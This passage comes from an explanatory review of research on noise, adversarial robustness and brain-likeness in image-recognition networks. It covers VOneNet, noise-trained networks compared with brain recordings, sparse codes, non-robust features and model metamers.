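| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

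Elsewhere in their paper, Preble and colleagues report much higher accuracies under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.166: 55% with full noise, 34% with diagonal noise, 24% with unstructured noise and 0% without noise. These figures and the ones in the table can't both be right, because the budgets are almost the same. The higher figures are close to the results reported for a budget of 0.10 (54%, 37% and 26% for the three kinds of noise), so 0.166 is probably a mistake.

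The larger problem is that Preble and colleagues don't report averaging gradients over the noise, the check that exposed parametric noise injection. One reassuring sign is that AutoPGD did more damage than the one-step or black-box attack. But full noise is strongest in the directions that attacks use, so it could mislead an attacker more than unstructured noise does. Without averaging, it is unclear how much of the gap between 33% and 4% is real. In any case, adversarial training did better, with 74% against projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.10, compared with 57% for full noise.

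The motion-blur result avoids this problem because blur doesn't depend on gradients. Full noise more than doubled accuracy on blurred images, while diagonal and unstructured noise didn't improve it, so the correlations must account for the gain. But Preble and colleagues shaped the noise using training images with the same kind and severity of blur as the test images, and they didn't compare this with the obvious alternative of training the network on blurred images directly.

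Noise shaped for one natural corruption rarely helped with another. Noise shaped by motion blur, for instance, gave little or no protection against rotation. It did help between some similar corruptions, such as two kinds of pixel noise, or snow and increased brightness. This kind of noise therefore makes a network tolerate a particular change without making its vision more robust in general.

Noise shaped by attacks transferred much better. The covariances from the three white-box attacks were interchangeable, and the covariance from random pixel noise worked about as well. Against AutoPGD at 0.04, noise shaped by random pixel noise gave 69% accuracy, and noise shaped by AutoPGD gave 72%. At 0.18, the former did better, with 33% against 25%.

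This helps explain the result. If $J$ is the matrix of each unit's sensitivity to each pixel, small pixel noise with variance $\eta^2$ changes the activity with covariance $\eta^2JJ^\top$. Adding noise with that covariance at the second layer has roughly the same effect on the layer as adding noise to the pixels, so training penalises sensitivity to the pixels as well as to the layer's activity. EVNet's early noise would reach its V1 stage in much the same form.

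Preble and colleagues also tested plain pixel noise, without any noise inside the network. It generally protected better than full noise against small and medium attacks, and worse against large ones. Combining the two worked best, but with pixel noise added, full noise had a much smaller advantage over unstructured noise.

These results are in some tension with the mouse hypothesis. An attack moves activity across the boundary between classes, so noise shaped by attacks should blur the classes, and under that hypothesis useful noise avoids doing so. Preble and colleagues argue that a boundary learned from limited data tilts in directions irrelevant to the task, and that attacks exploit the tilt. Noise in those directions would straighten the boundary. But training errors were consistently higher with full noise shaped by attacks than with diagonal or unstructured noise, while for natural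 corruptions all three were about the same. Noise shaped by attacks therefore seems to make the classes harder to tell apart, and Preble and colleagues accept that they haven't found the ideal shape.

The brain would also need another way to develop such noise, because it doesn't get matched pairs of clean and altered images. Preble and colleagues suggest that Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons changes according to their joint activity, might shape the correlations, but they haven't tested this.

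### Noise in later layers

The value of correlations also depends on the layer. Preble and colleagues added noise to each of the first five layers of their network in turn. The noise always worked better in the three convolutional layers than in the two after them. Under AutoPGD at 0.10, noise in the first layer gave 49% accuracy with full covariance, 56% with diagonal covariance and 50% without structure. Full-covariance noise in the second layer gave 54%, slightly less than the best first-layer result, so a designer who can choose the layer may not need correlations to resist an attack of this size. For motion blur, full-covariance noise was clearly the best kind in every layer, and it worked best in the second and third.

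The brain has the opposite arrangement, with responses that vary less in the eye than in the cortex. Preble and colleagues reply that their whole network may be a better model of a piece of cortex, with the pixels representing the input from the eye. EVNet models the eye and thalamus explicitly, and a modest amount of early noise did help it. The comparison with biology therefore depends on which part of the brain each layer represents.

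Preble and colleagues obtained similar results when they added noise after the first block of a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. At the best noise strength for each of two attack budgets, 4/255 and 8/255, the transformer resisted attacks on CIFAR-10 significantly better with full noise. That test used four training runs, and neither network had noise in more than one internal layer at a time.

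## Does noise make a network's inner workings more like a brain's?

Noise can make a network harder to fool without making it more like a brain. To find out whether it does both, researchers have compared networks with brain recordings from monkeys and with human brain scans. They have also trained networks to match brain recordings, then tested whether this made the networks more robust.

### V1 scores and resistance to attack

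Dapello and colleagues measured a network's neural predictivity in V1 by using regression to predict, from a layer's activity, the responses of 102 macaque neurons to 450 images of textures and visual noise. Each round of fitting used only 405 images, while a single layer can have hundreds of thousands of units. With that many inputs, an ordinary regression could fit any set of responses perfectly and still predict new ones badly. They therefore used partial least squares, which first reduces the layer's activity to a few weighted sums that vary closely with the neurons' responses.

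Dapello and colleagues compared 30 networks' V1 scores with their accuracy under the three weakest attacks from the VOneNet tests. The correlation was 0.85, so a linear fit would account for 72% of the variance in accuracy. It rose to 0.94 when they divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images, so general differences in network quality can't explain the link. With attacks four times as large, the correlation was 0.82.

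Three of the 30 networks were adversarially trained ResNet50s, which had the highest V1 scores and lost hardly any accuracy to the weak attacks. A few extreme points like these can inflate a correlation. Without them, the correlation was 0.73, and the line would account for 53% of the differences. Many of the other 27 networks were variants of the same few designs, so they provide less evidence than 27 unrelated designs would.

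A correlation also can't show that resembling V1 makes a network robust. VOneNet tested this more directly by building in the resemblance. Its VOneBlock explained 37.5% of the variance in the V1 responses, more than any network with standard training and about as much as the adversarially trained ones. A bank of Gabor filters with settings from an earlier V1 model explained only 29.6%, so the match depended on the choice of filters.

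VOneNet had almost the same V1 score with and without its noise, but removing the noise cut VOneResNet50's accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 20.5%. Based on the trend across the 30 networks, a network with such a high V1 score should have resisted attacks far better than the version without noise did. Dapello and colleagues concluded that the relationship between robustness and V1 scores is "far from resolved".

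The similar scores are less surprising given that the VOneBlock's filters are fixed, so training with noise can't make the front end any more or less like V1. If noise makes VOneNet more brain-like, the change must be in the later layers, and comparing the front end with V1 neurons wouldn't detect it. The result shows that a network can have a V1-like front end without being robust, but not what noise does to the rest of the network.

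### Are robust networks better models of the brain?

A network can predict brain responses to ordinary images well and still respond very differently from a brain when an image changes slightly. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI responses* tested this with encoding models, which use a network's activity to predict brain activity. The brain data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity through changes in blood supply. Small adversarial changes to a picture greatly altered the predicted brain response, and the size of the effect varied between models that had predicted ordinary responses about equally well.

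In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found the same fragility in most of the highly predictive models they examined. They also looked at the directions in which small changes to an image most affected a model's predictions. These directions were brain-like in networks that had been made robust, but not in standard ones.

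It is less clear whether making a network robust improves its overall predictions of brain activity. In the macaque V1 data, the adversarially trained networks had the best scores. In the study of human fMRI responses, adversarial training made the encoding models more robust but less accurate. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) reported an improvement for hearing. Controversial stimuli, which are chosen because different networks make different predictions about them, can separate networks that would score about the same on ordinary stimuli. This may partly explain why the studies disagree.

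These results are about robust networks rather than noisy ones. Even if robustness always made a network a better model of the brain, noise might produce a different kind of robustness from adversarial training. Noise affected the clouds of responses in VOneResNet50 differently from how adversarial training affected those in ResNet50.

### Training on noisy pictures

The most direct comparison between noise training and the human brain added noise to the pictures, not to the network's units. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) first tested 20 people and eight standard networks on 800 noisy photographs of objects from 16 categories.

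They used two kinds of noise. Pixel noise changes every pixel independently, like static on an old television. Phase-scrambled noise has the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as a natural image, but the detail is rearranged into meaningless cloudy patterns. For each kind, they measured how much of the picture had to be present for people or networks to get half the answers right, on a scale from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the picture). A lower threshold means better recognition in noise.

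People had a threshold of 0.255 for pixel noise and 0.315 for phase-scrambled noise. The standard networks' thresholds were much higher and in the opposite order, at 0.535 for pixel noise and 0.446 for phase-scrambled noise. Their greater difficulty with pixel noise was unexpected, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of that noise and keeps most of the object. The networks evidently didn't do this averaging well.

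Jang and colleagues then trained VGG-19, a standard image network with 19 layers, on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures with each kind of noise. The trained network had lower thresholds than all 20 people. It also did better with pixel noise than with phase-scrambled noise, as people do. Training on heavy noise alone had made the network worse at recognising clean pictures, but including clean pictures avoided this.

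A network can outperform people at a task without working the way they do, so a second experiment compared them picture by picture. In another 20 sessions of human testing, observers watched photographs slowly emerge from pixel noise and stopped the display when they recognised the object. The noise-trained network's thresholds for individual pictures correlated at 0.53 with the human thresholds, compared with 0.24 for a control version of VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures only. When Jang and colleagues split the human observers into two halves, the correlation between the halves was 0.94. Noise training therefore made the network's difficulties more like people's, but most of the pattern remained unexplained.

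Eight people viewed 16 pictures in a high-resolution fMRI scanner, each shown clean, with pixel noise and with phase-scrambled noise. For each visual area and each layer of the network, Jang and colleagues made a representational similarity matrix, a table of how alike the responses are for all 1,128 pairs of the 48 images. They then correlated the brain's tables with the network's. Unlike the V1 score, this method doesn't fit weights to make the network's activity match the brain's.

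The noise-trained and control networks matched the brain equally well in layers 1 to 3. From layer 4 onwards, the noise-trained network matched it better, both in early visual areas such as V1 and in later areas that respond to objects. This fits the effects of noise training, which hardly changed the first layer's weights but did change those of the other convolutional layers. The disturbance from pixel noise grew from layer to layer in the control network, which had no noise training, but shrank in the noise-trained network. VOneResNet50's later layers also removed much of the noise that its front end added, so it and the noise-trained network may have learned similar kinds of averaging.

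However, two thirds of the images shown in the scanner contained the same kinds of noise the network had trained on. A network that handles such noise well should respond to a noisy picture of an elephant much as it does to a clean one, and the human brain does this too. The better match could come entirely from this shared tolerance of noise, so it doesn't show that the noise-trained network would be a better model of how the brain responds to clean pictures.

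Training with only one of the two kinds of noise improved recognition mainly under that kind of noise, although training with pixel noise also helped with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. A noise-trained version that learned all 1,000 ImageNet categories did better than the standard network on 102 photographs of vehicles in rain, snow, fog and similar conditions.

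Jang and colleagues suggest that people acquire some of their tolerance of noise by learning to see in poor conditions, noting that children get much better at recognising objects in pixel noise between the ages of 3 and 5. That noise comes from the outside world, whereas neural noise arises even when the picture is clear. Training with either small pixel noise or internal noise penalises sensitivity to small changes, so some of the findings may apply to both. But the experiment doesn't show that noise in a network's units would have the same effect on its match with the brain.

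### Training a network to match brain recordings

If brain-like responses are a source of robustness, then training a network to respond more like a brain should make it more robust, even without noise. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tested this with recordings from mouse V1. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time. They repeated 100 of the photographs ten times to measure how much each neuron's response varied.

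They used the recordings to make a similarity table, giving more weight to reliable neurons. If $\sigma_a$ is how much neuron $a$'s average response differs between photographs, and $\eta_a$ is how much its response to the same photograph varies between trials, its weight is $\sigma_a/\eta_a$. They then trained a ResNet18 to classify small grey photographs while also matching the table. For each pair of photographs $i$ and $j$, the penalty was

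$$\left[\operatorname{arctanh}\left(S_{ij}^{\text{network}}\right)-\operatorname{arctanh}\left(S_{ij}^{\text{mouse}}\right)\right]^2,$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the two responses, from −1 to 1. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so a difference between 0.90 and 0.95 costs more than one between 0 and 0.05.

Most of the photographs were shown only once, and neural noise made the similarities from single trials unreliable. For the photographs shown repeatedly, single-trial similarities correlated at only 0.39 with similarities averaged over trials. Li and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, the mouse's running speed, and the position and size of its pupil. This removed random variation and accounted for the effects of movement. Similarities based on the network's predictions correlated at 0.73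 with the averaged ones.

Matching the cleaned-up table made the ResNet18 much better at recognising noisy photographs. At the highest noise level, its accuracy was about 50%, compared with about 20% for the same network without the extra penalty. Matching the raw recordings didn't help as much. The useful part of the recordings was thus the stable relationship between the mouse's responses to different photographs, which neural noise obscured. Noise may still have helped to shape those stable responses while the mouse's visual system was developing.

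The gains against adversarial attacks were smaller. Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify each of 1,000 test images. The table gives the median size of that change, with colour values from 0 to 1. One control matched the network to a shuffled version of the mouse table, in which the similarities no longer belonged to the right photographs, and another matched it to a layer of VGG-19.

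| What the network had to match | Smallest $L_\infty$ change | Smallest $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled mouse table | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| VGG-19 layer | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse table | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled table produced about half of the gain on both measures, so only the other half can come from information about which photographs look alike to a mouse. All the changes in the $L_\infty$ column are smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary image. An adversarially trained network had a median of 0.029, more than eight times that of the mouse-matched network.

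Later work with human brain scans found a clearer difference from the controls. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which researchers trained the second-to-last layer of an image network to match fMRI responses from one of seven visual areas. Training on areas later in the visual pathway made the network more robust than training on early areas such as V1. Control networks trained to match random signals or responses to the wrong pictures didn't get the same benefit.

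Shao and colleagues investigated whether these networks were robust because they relied on coarser patterns. Spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across an image, measures how fine a pattern is. Researchers had proposed that robust networks rely on low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, instead of the fine detail that standard networks often use. Others had found that people recognise objects mainly from a narrow middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, known as the human channel.

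Shao and colleagues measured which frequencies a network relied on by computing adversarial perturbations and breaking them down by frequency. An attack limited in size should concentrate on the patterns the network is most sensitive to. Across the guided and control networks, those with more of the perturbation in the human channel were more robust (rank correlation 0.98). The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for fine detail between 56 and 112 cycles per image.

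An experiment contradicted most of the frequency-based explanation that these figures seem to strongly support. Shao and colleagues trained new networks with 30% or 50% of the training images altered to preserve only a chosen frequency band. They scrambled the other frequencies by moving their light and dark stripes around, which destroys the information in those frequencies without blurring the image. The perturbations confirmed that the networks relied more on the intended band after this training.

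Networks steered towards the human channel, either alone or together with the lowest frequencies, became less robust than ordinary ones. Networks steered only towards low frequencies were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so, although their reliance on those frequencies had changed far more than in the brain-guided networks. A conference abstract on the same project, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models*, reports no improvement in robustness from any of these changes. According to both accounts, frequency doesn't explain the benefit of matching the brain.

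Steering by frequency also did little to make the networks' similarity tables resemble those of human visual areas. Shao and colleagues suggest that the brain-guided networks are robust because their responses to images of the same category are close together and easy to separate from their responses to other categories. On this view, a preference for certain frequencies is a side effect. They didn't test this explanation in the 2026 experiments, though they cite earlier evidence that the guided networks have more compact categories.

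The same frequency explanation might apply to noise. Natural images have less contrast in fine detail than in broad shapes, so noise that is equally strong at every frequency should drown out the fine detail first. But the VOneNet experiments don't fit a simple preference for coarse patterns either, since removing the fine-striped filters lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points. A test like Shao and colleagues' on networks trained with and without internal noise could show how much the frequencies they rely on differ.

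### Retina-like and V1-like filters

VOneNet has brain-like filters because its designers built them in. It would be stronger evidence that noise makes networks resemble brains if a network developed such filters by itself when trained with noise.

Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, looked for the best way to send information about natural images through a population of noisy neurons. Their model had 100 neurons, each of which applied a filter to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and turned the result into a firing rate. The response of neuron $j$ to an image patch $x$ was

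$$r_j=f_j\left(w_j^\top(x+n_x)\right)+n_r,$$

where $w_j$ is the filter, $f_j$ converts its output to a firing rate, $n_x$ is noise in the input, and $n_r$ is noise in the response. They adjusted the filters and the conversion functions to maximise

$$I(X;R)-\sum_j\lambda_j\langle r_j\rangle.$$

The first term is the information that the responses $R$ carry about the images $X$. The second is a penalty for energy use that rises with each neuron's average firing rate, with a weight of $\lambda_j$ per spike. Neither term measures object recognition or similarity to a brain.

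When the pixels had noise of 0.4 standard deviations and the responses had noise twice as large as the average response, the filters developed a centre and a surround, like those in EVNet's model of the retina and thalamus. As in the primate retina, the model's neurons that responded to dark spots outnumbered those that responded to bright ones, by 59 to 41, and each covered a smaller area.

As a control, Karklin and Simoncelli also trained the model with much less noise, setting the standard deviation of both kinds to 0.1. The filters became small oriented stripes like those in V1. Both versions of the model included the energy cost, so the difference must be due to the noise. When tested under heavy noise, the filters learned with little noise transmitted about 10 fewer bits per image patch than those learned with heavy noise, or needed about 50% more spikes to transmit the same amount.

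Adding noise can make a code more like the retina's, while removing it makes the same code more like V1's. This weakens the idea that more noise makes a network more like the brain in general. It also doesn't match the visual pathway, where cells in V1 vary more from trial to trial than cells in the retina. However, the model treats each population as if it received the image directly, whereas V1 receives input that the retina and thalamus have already processed, so the model's results may not apply to V1 in the same way.

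### Sparse codes

Noise can also make a network's code sparser, meaning that fewer of its units are active for any one input. By one estimate, about 15% of the brain's neurons are firing at any given time, while artificial networks often have far more of their units active. The usual explanation for the brain's sparsity is that spikes take a lot of energy. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) propose that the need to cope with noise may be the main reason, and the energy saving an extra benefit.

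In one study, a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units was trained to remove added Gaussian noise from small colour photographs. The units were rectified, meaning that they passed on positive sums and replaced negative ones with zero. As the noise increased, each unit became inactive for more of the images, until only a small, fairly constant number responded to any one image. The network had no penalty on energy use or activity.

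The rectification explains much of this. Suppose the noise reaching a unit has standard deviation $s$ before the unit discards negative values. If the unit's noise-free sum is far above zero, all of the noise gets through, and its average squared size is $s^2$. If the sum is zero, this falls to $0.5s^2$. If the sum is $2s$ below zero, it falls to $0.006s^2$, because the noise rarely lifts the sum above zero. A unit that isn't needed for an image therefore does least harm when its sum is well below zero, while a needed unit's sum should be well above zero so that noise can't easily switch it off.

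Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Instead, the units specialised in patterns that stand out strongly from the noise in some images and are absent from most others. With enough noise, many of the learned filters looked like the striped filters of V1 or the centre-and-surround filters of the retina. As in Karklin and Simoncelli's model, more noise increased the proportion of centre-and-surround filters.

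Bricken and colleagues found that the same networks generally didn't become sparse without noise. They also report that replacing the noise with Bishop's penalty on sensitivity produced neither sparse activity nor brain-like filters. Bishop's result holds only for small noise, whereas this effect depends on noise large enough to push units across their threshold.

The effect persisted after the noise was removed. In image-classifying networks trained without noise, 66% of units were active. When Bricken and colleagues trained with noise of 0.1 or 0.3 and then gradually removed it, 55% and 45% were active, and accuracy was slightly higher than without noise (94.3% compared with 93.4%). They got proportionally larger reductions in a small language model by adding noise inside the network, just before the second half of each processing block. After they trained it with fairly strong noise and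 then removed the noise, 6%, 2% and 13% of units were active in its three blocks, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% without noise.

The results were less encouraging in AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks that VOneNet builds on. Training it with pixel noise and then removing the noise left its accuracy on new images about 20 points lower. It had fewer active units, but only because many had stopped responding to any image, which made the network smaller without making its code sparse.

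In another of these experiments, Bricken and colleagues added noise only before the second or third layer of a three-layer network. Training made the weights in the earlier layers very large, which made the signal so strong that the noise hardly affected it. The same amplification might explain why noise helped a plain ResNet50 less than it helped VOneNet, but whether it happened in the ResNet50 is still unknown.

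Bricken and colleagues didn't compare their filters with recorded neurons, so the resemblance to biological filters is only visual. Striped filters are weak evidence for a role of noise. Bricken and colleagues' networks developed them without noise when the researchers penalised activity directly and kept the weights at a fixed size, and Karklin and Simoncelli's model developed them when noise was low. Centre-and-surround filters are more informative, because they became more common as noise increased in both studies.

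Neither study shows that these codes make a network resist attacks. Bricken and colleagues explicitly avoid that claim, because both noise and sparse activity can make gradient-based attacks unreliable. Testing it would require attacking the sparse networks after the noise is removed, including with some attacks that don't use gradients. A unit far below its threshold provides no gradient, even when a larger change to the image would activate it.

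## Do networks trained with noise use the features that people use?

A network can respond to noisy pictures much as the brain does and still use different features from people to recognise a dog. The most ambitious claim for noise is that training with it leads networks to use the same features as people, because noise makes non-robust features too unreliable to be worth learning.

Many features can survive noise, including some that people ignore, so a network trained with noise needn't use the features that people use. The claim that it does needs testing, and most of the relevant experiments used adversarially trained networks instead of noisy ones.

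### Learning from labels that look wrong

The evidence that standard networks rely on non-robust features comes largely from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any number $f(x)$ that a network could compute from an image $x$, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the two classes have labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful when $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the most harmful change $\delta$ within the budget:

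$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0.$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second, like the faint feature B in the earlier two-feature example.

To test how useful such features are in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training image. They added a small adversarial perturbation that made a standard network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, these images look like the original photographs with random labels. But a new network trained only on them classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On nine broad categories from ImageNet, the same procedure gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

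Traces of visible features in the perturbations could explain some of this accuracy, but a second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that they explain all of it. Ilyas and colleagues gave every image of a class the same wrong label, for example by labelling all dogs as cats, so a network that relied on visible features would mislabel ordinary test photographs. The new networks still labelled 43.7% and 64.4% of those photographs correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in natural photographs and help to predict their labels.

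They also tried the reverse, removing non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated photograph until it produced much the same response as the training image in the last layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered photographs was somewhat robust, even though its training included no attacks. So removing non-robust features can make a network more robust, and noise might have a similar effect by masking them.

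But some successful attacks don't use such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Noise could protect a network from bugs without changing which features it uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

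People may use some non-robust features too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, noise strong enough to hide these features would also remove details that help people.

### Which features survive

Ilyas and colleagues worked out a simple case that also helps to compare noise with adversarial training. Two classes have averages $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. Standard training learns the true $\Sigma$. Adversarial training with a small $L_2$ budget instead learns

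$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is smaller for larger budgets. In a direction where the true variance is $s$, this formula gives a variance larger than $s$ by between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$. Training with Gaussian noise of variance $\eta^2$ gives $\Sigma+\eta^2I$, which is larger by exactly $\eta^2$ in every direction. In this simple case, then, the two methods have almost the same effect. Both make faint features seem less reliable than they are, whether or not people use them.

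Ilyas and colleagues concluded that training networks to be both robust and interpretable will require building in explicit assumptions about human vision. Training with noise builds in only the assumption that small changes don't matter.

Some features that survive noise are strong but irrelevant. If most photographs of cows show grass, a green background helps to predict the label, and moderate noise barely disturbs it. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed linear regression with core features and spurious ones like the grass. Adversarial training with an $L_1$ or $L_2$ budget increased reliance on the spurious features. With an $L_\infty$ budget, this happened only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

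Training with noise can also make a network rely more on the background. Suppose a shape feature averages +0.5 for cows and −0.5 for camels, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a background feature averages +2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 2. The best weights are 8 for shape and 0.5 for background, so the background contributes a fifth of the average score. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to both features during training changes the weights to 1.6 and 0.47, and the background then contributes more than half.

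Training with noise makes the classifier more robust, since an attacker must shift each feature by 0.84 instead of 0.59 to cancel the average score. When the noise is turned off for testing, training with noise lowers accuracy only from 98.7% to 95.6% on the usual backgrounds, but from 91.0% to 44.5% when the cows stand on sand and the camels on grass.

Training that weakens faint features can move a network towards or away from the features that people use, depending on the data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) found that $L_\infty$ perturbations can reduce reliance on spurious features if those features are correlated with the labels but don't fully dominate.

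### Pictures made from robust networks

A researcher can see some of a network's features by changing an image step by step to raise the network's score for a chosen class. The changed image looks like that class to a person if the network was adversarially trained, but not if it was a standard network. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) found that the changed images also look like the chosen class for networks with randomized smoothing. This is the most direct evidence that noise favours features people can see. But these networks both train on noisy images and vote over noisy copies, and it isn't clear which matters. If the voting does, the result may not apply to VOneNet, which doesn't vote.

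*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) provides some theory behind the result. It examines how the training error changes as Gaussian noise increases, and derives an objective that aligns the network's gradients. Conversely, in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks to have gradients that make sense to people, and the networks became more robust.

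Images altered using adversarially trained networks can change what people report seeing. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained ResNet50s to alter photographs so that people would see a chosen animal category, out of nine. At an $L_2$ budget of 30, about a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations from a standard network had no such effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the intended animal within the same budget.

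More robust networks weren't always better at steering people's answers. A network trained against perturbations of size 3 steered them more efficiently than one trained at size 10, and both were far more efficient than one trained at size 1.

However, a picture can pass this test if it contains enough of the features that people use. The network that produced it may still use other features that people ignore, or fail to use some that people need.

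### What robust networks ignore

Metamers test for the second of these problems. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to a person, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

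They started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert},$$

where $A$ is the activity of one layer in response to a natural photograph and $A'$ is its activity in response to the synthetic image. If the match is close enough, all later layers respond in nearly the same way too, and the network gives both images the same label. Ilyas and colleagues had used much the same procedure to make their robust training images. If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should also put the metamer in the same category as the photograph.

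People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Their accuracy fell close to chance on metamers from the last layers of ten standard networks, and many of these metamers looked like noise. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable for every network tested, but those from the late layers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs.

As a control, Feather and colleagues trained networks with random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones, but these networks didn't show the same benefit. Random perturbations of that size are very weak. At an $L_2$ size of 3, which Feather and colleagues used in their robustness tests, random noise changes each colour value by about 0.008, or two brightness levels. The weakest noise in the randomized smoothing results was 32 times stronger. The control therefore shows that adversarial perturbations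 have a benefit that equally small random ones lack, but it doesn't show what larger noise would do.

The hearing networks gave similar results. Training with adversarial perturbations to the cochleagram, the output of the model of the ear, made metamers more recognisable than training with perturbations to the sound wave did. Perturbing an internal stage during training can therefore work better than perturbing the input. But here too, random perturbations of equal size didn't bring the same improvement.

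Feather and colleagues also tested VOneAlexNet, a VOneNet with an AlexNet back end. They compared it with LowpassAlexNet, which smooths its internal responses before reducing their resolution, so that fine patterns don't turn into false coarse ones. The two networks resisted adversarial attacks equally well, and better than a standard AlexNet. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's. Other artificial networks also recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers better, at least when the metamers came from its intermediate layers.

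This experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of the argument for noise, and the result goes against it. A network with a noisy front end was as robust as one that used smoothing, but the image changes it ignored were less like the ones people ignore. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because VOneAlexNet also has fixed V1 filters. Comparing metamers from VOneAlexNets trained with and without noise would isolate it.

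Robustness was generally a poor predictor of how recognisable a network's metamers were. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between adversarial robustness and the recognisability of last-layer metamers was 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. The correlation between robustness to common corruptions and recognisability was −0.16, also not significant.

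Noise might not fix the problem, because Bishop's penalty only discourages a network from responding to small changes. Only the need to label the training images correctly discourages it from ignoring large changes, and a network can often label those images correctly using just some of the features that people use.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which robust networks gave different answers, then asked people to decide. All four networks were adversarially trained, and none used noise.

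For each pair of networks, they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and searched for an image that one network confidently labelled as the first and the other as the second. They adjusted the inputs to an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so the results contained object-like forms. The search used only the networks' outputs, so misleading gradients couldn't affect it. It produced 1,008 images. They showed each image to ten of the 60 participants, who chose between its two classes.

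Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to test it. The majority choice of the other people who saw an image matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks stayed near 50% even on images where all ten people agreed, so their low match with people wasn't simply due to ambiguous images.

The average score across the four networks had to be 50%, because two networks disagree on every image and each human answer matches exactly one of them. The informative result is that none of the four did better than the others. A network that categorised images as people do would have stood out. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, such a network scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

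Seventeen other networks give a fairer measure of how far robust networks in general are from people, because they played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they didn't share a set of non-human features either. The more robust of the 17 weren't significantly closer to people.

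The result doesn't contradict Gaziv and colleagues' success in steering human judgments. A network can share some features with people and still draw the boundaries between categories differently. Adversarial training may also bring networks closer to human perception than standard training does. According to Reznik and colleagues, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) had already compared adversarially trained networks with standard ones on simpler images, and people's judgments tended to agree with the adversarially trained network rather than the standard ones.

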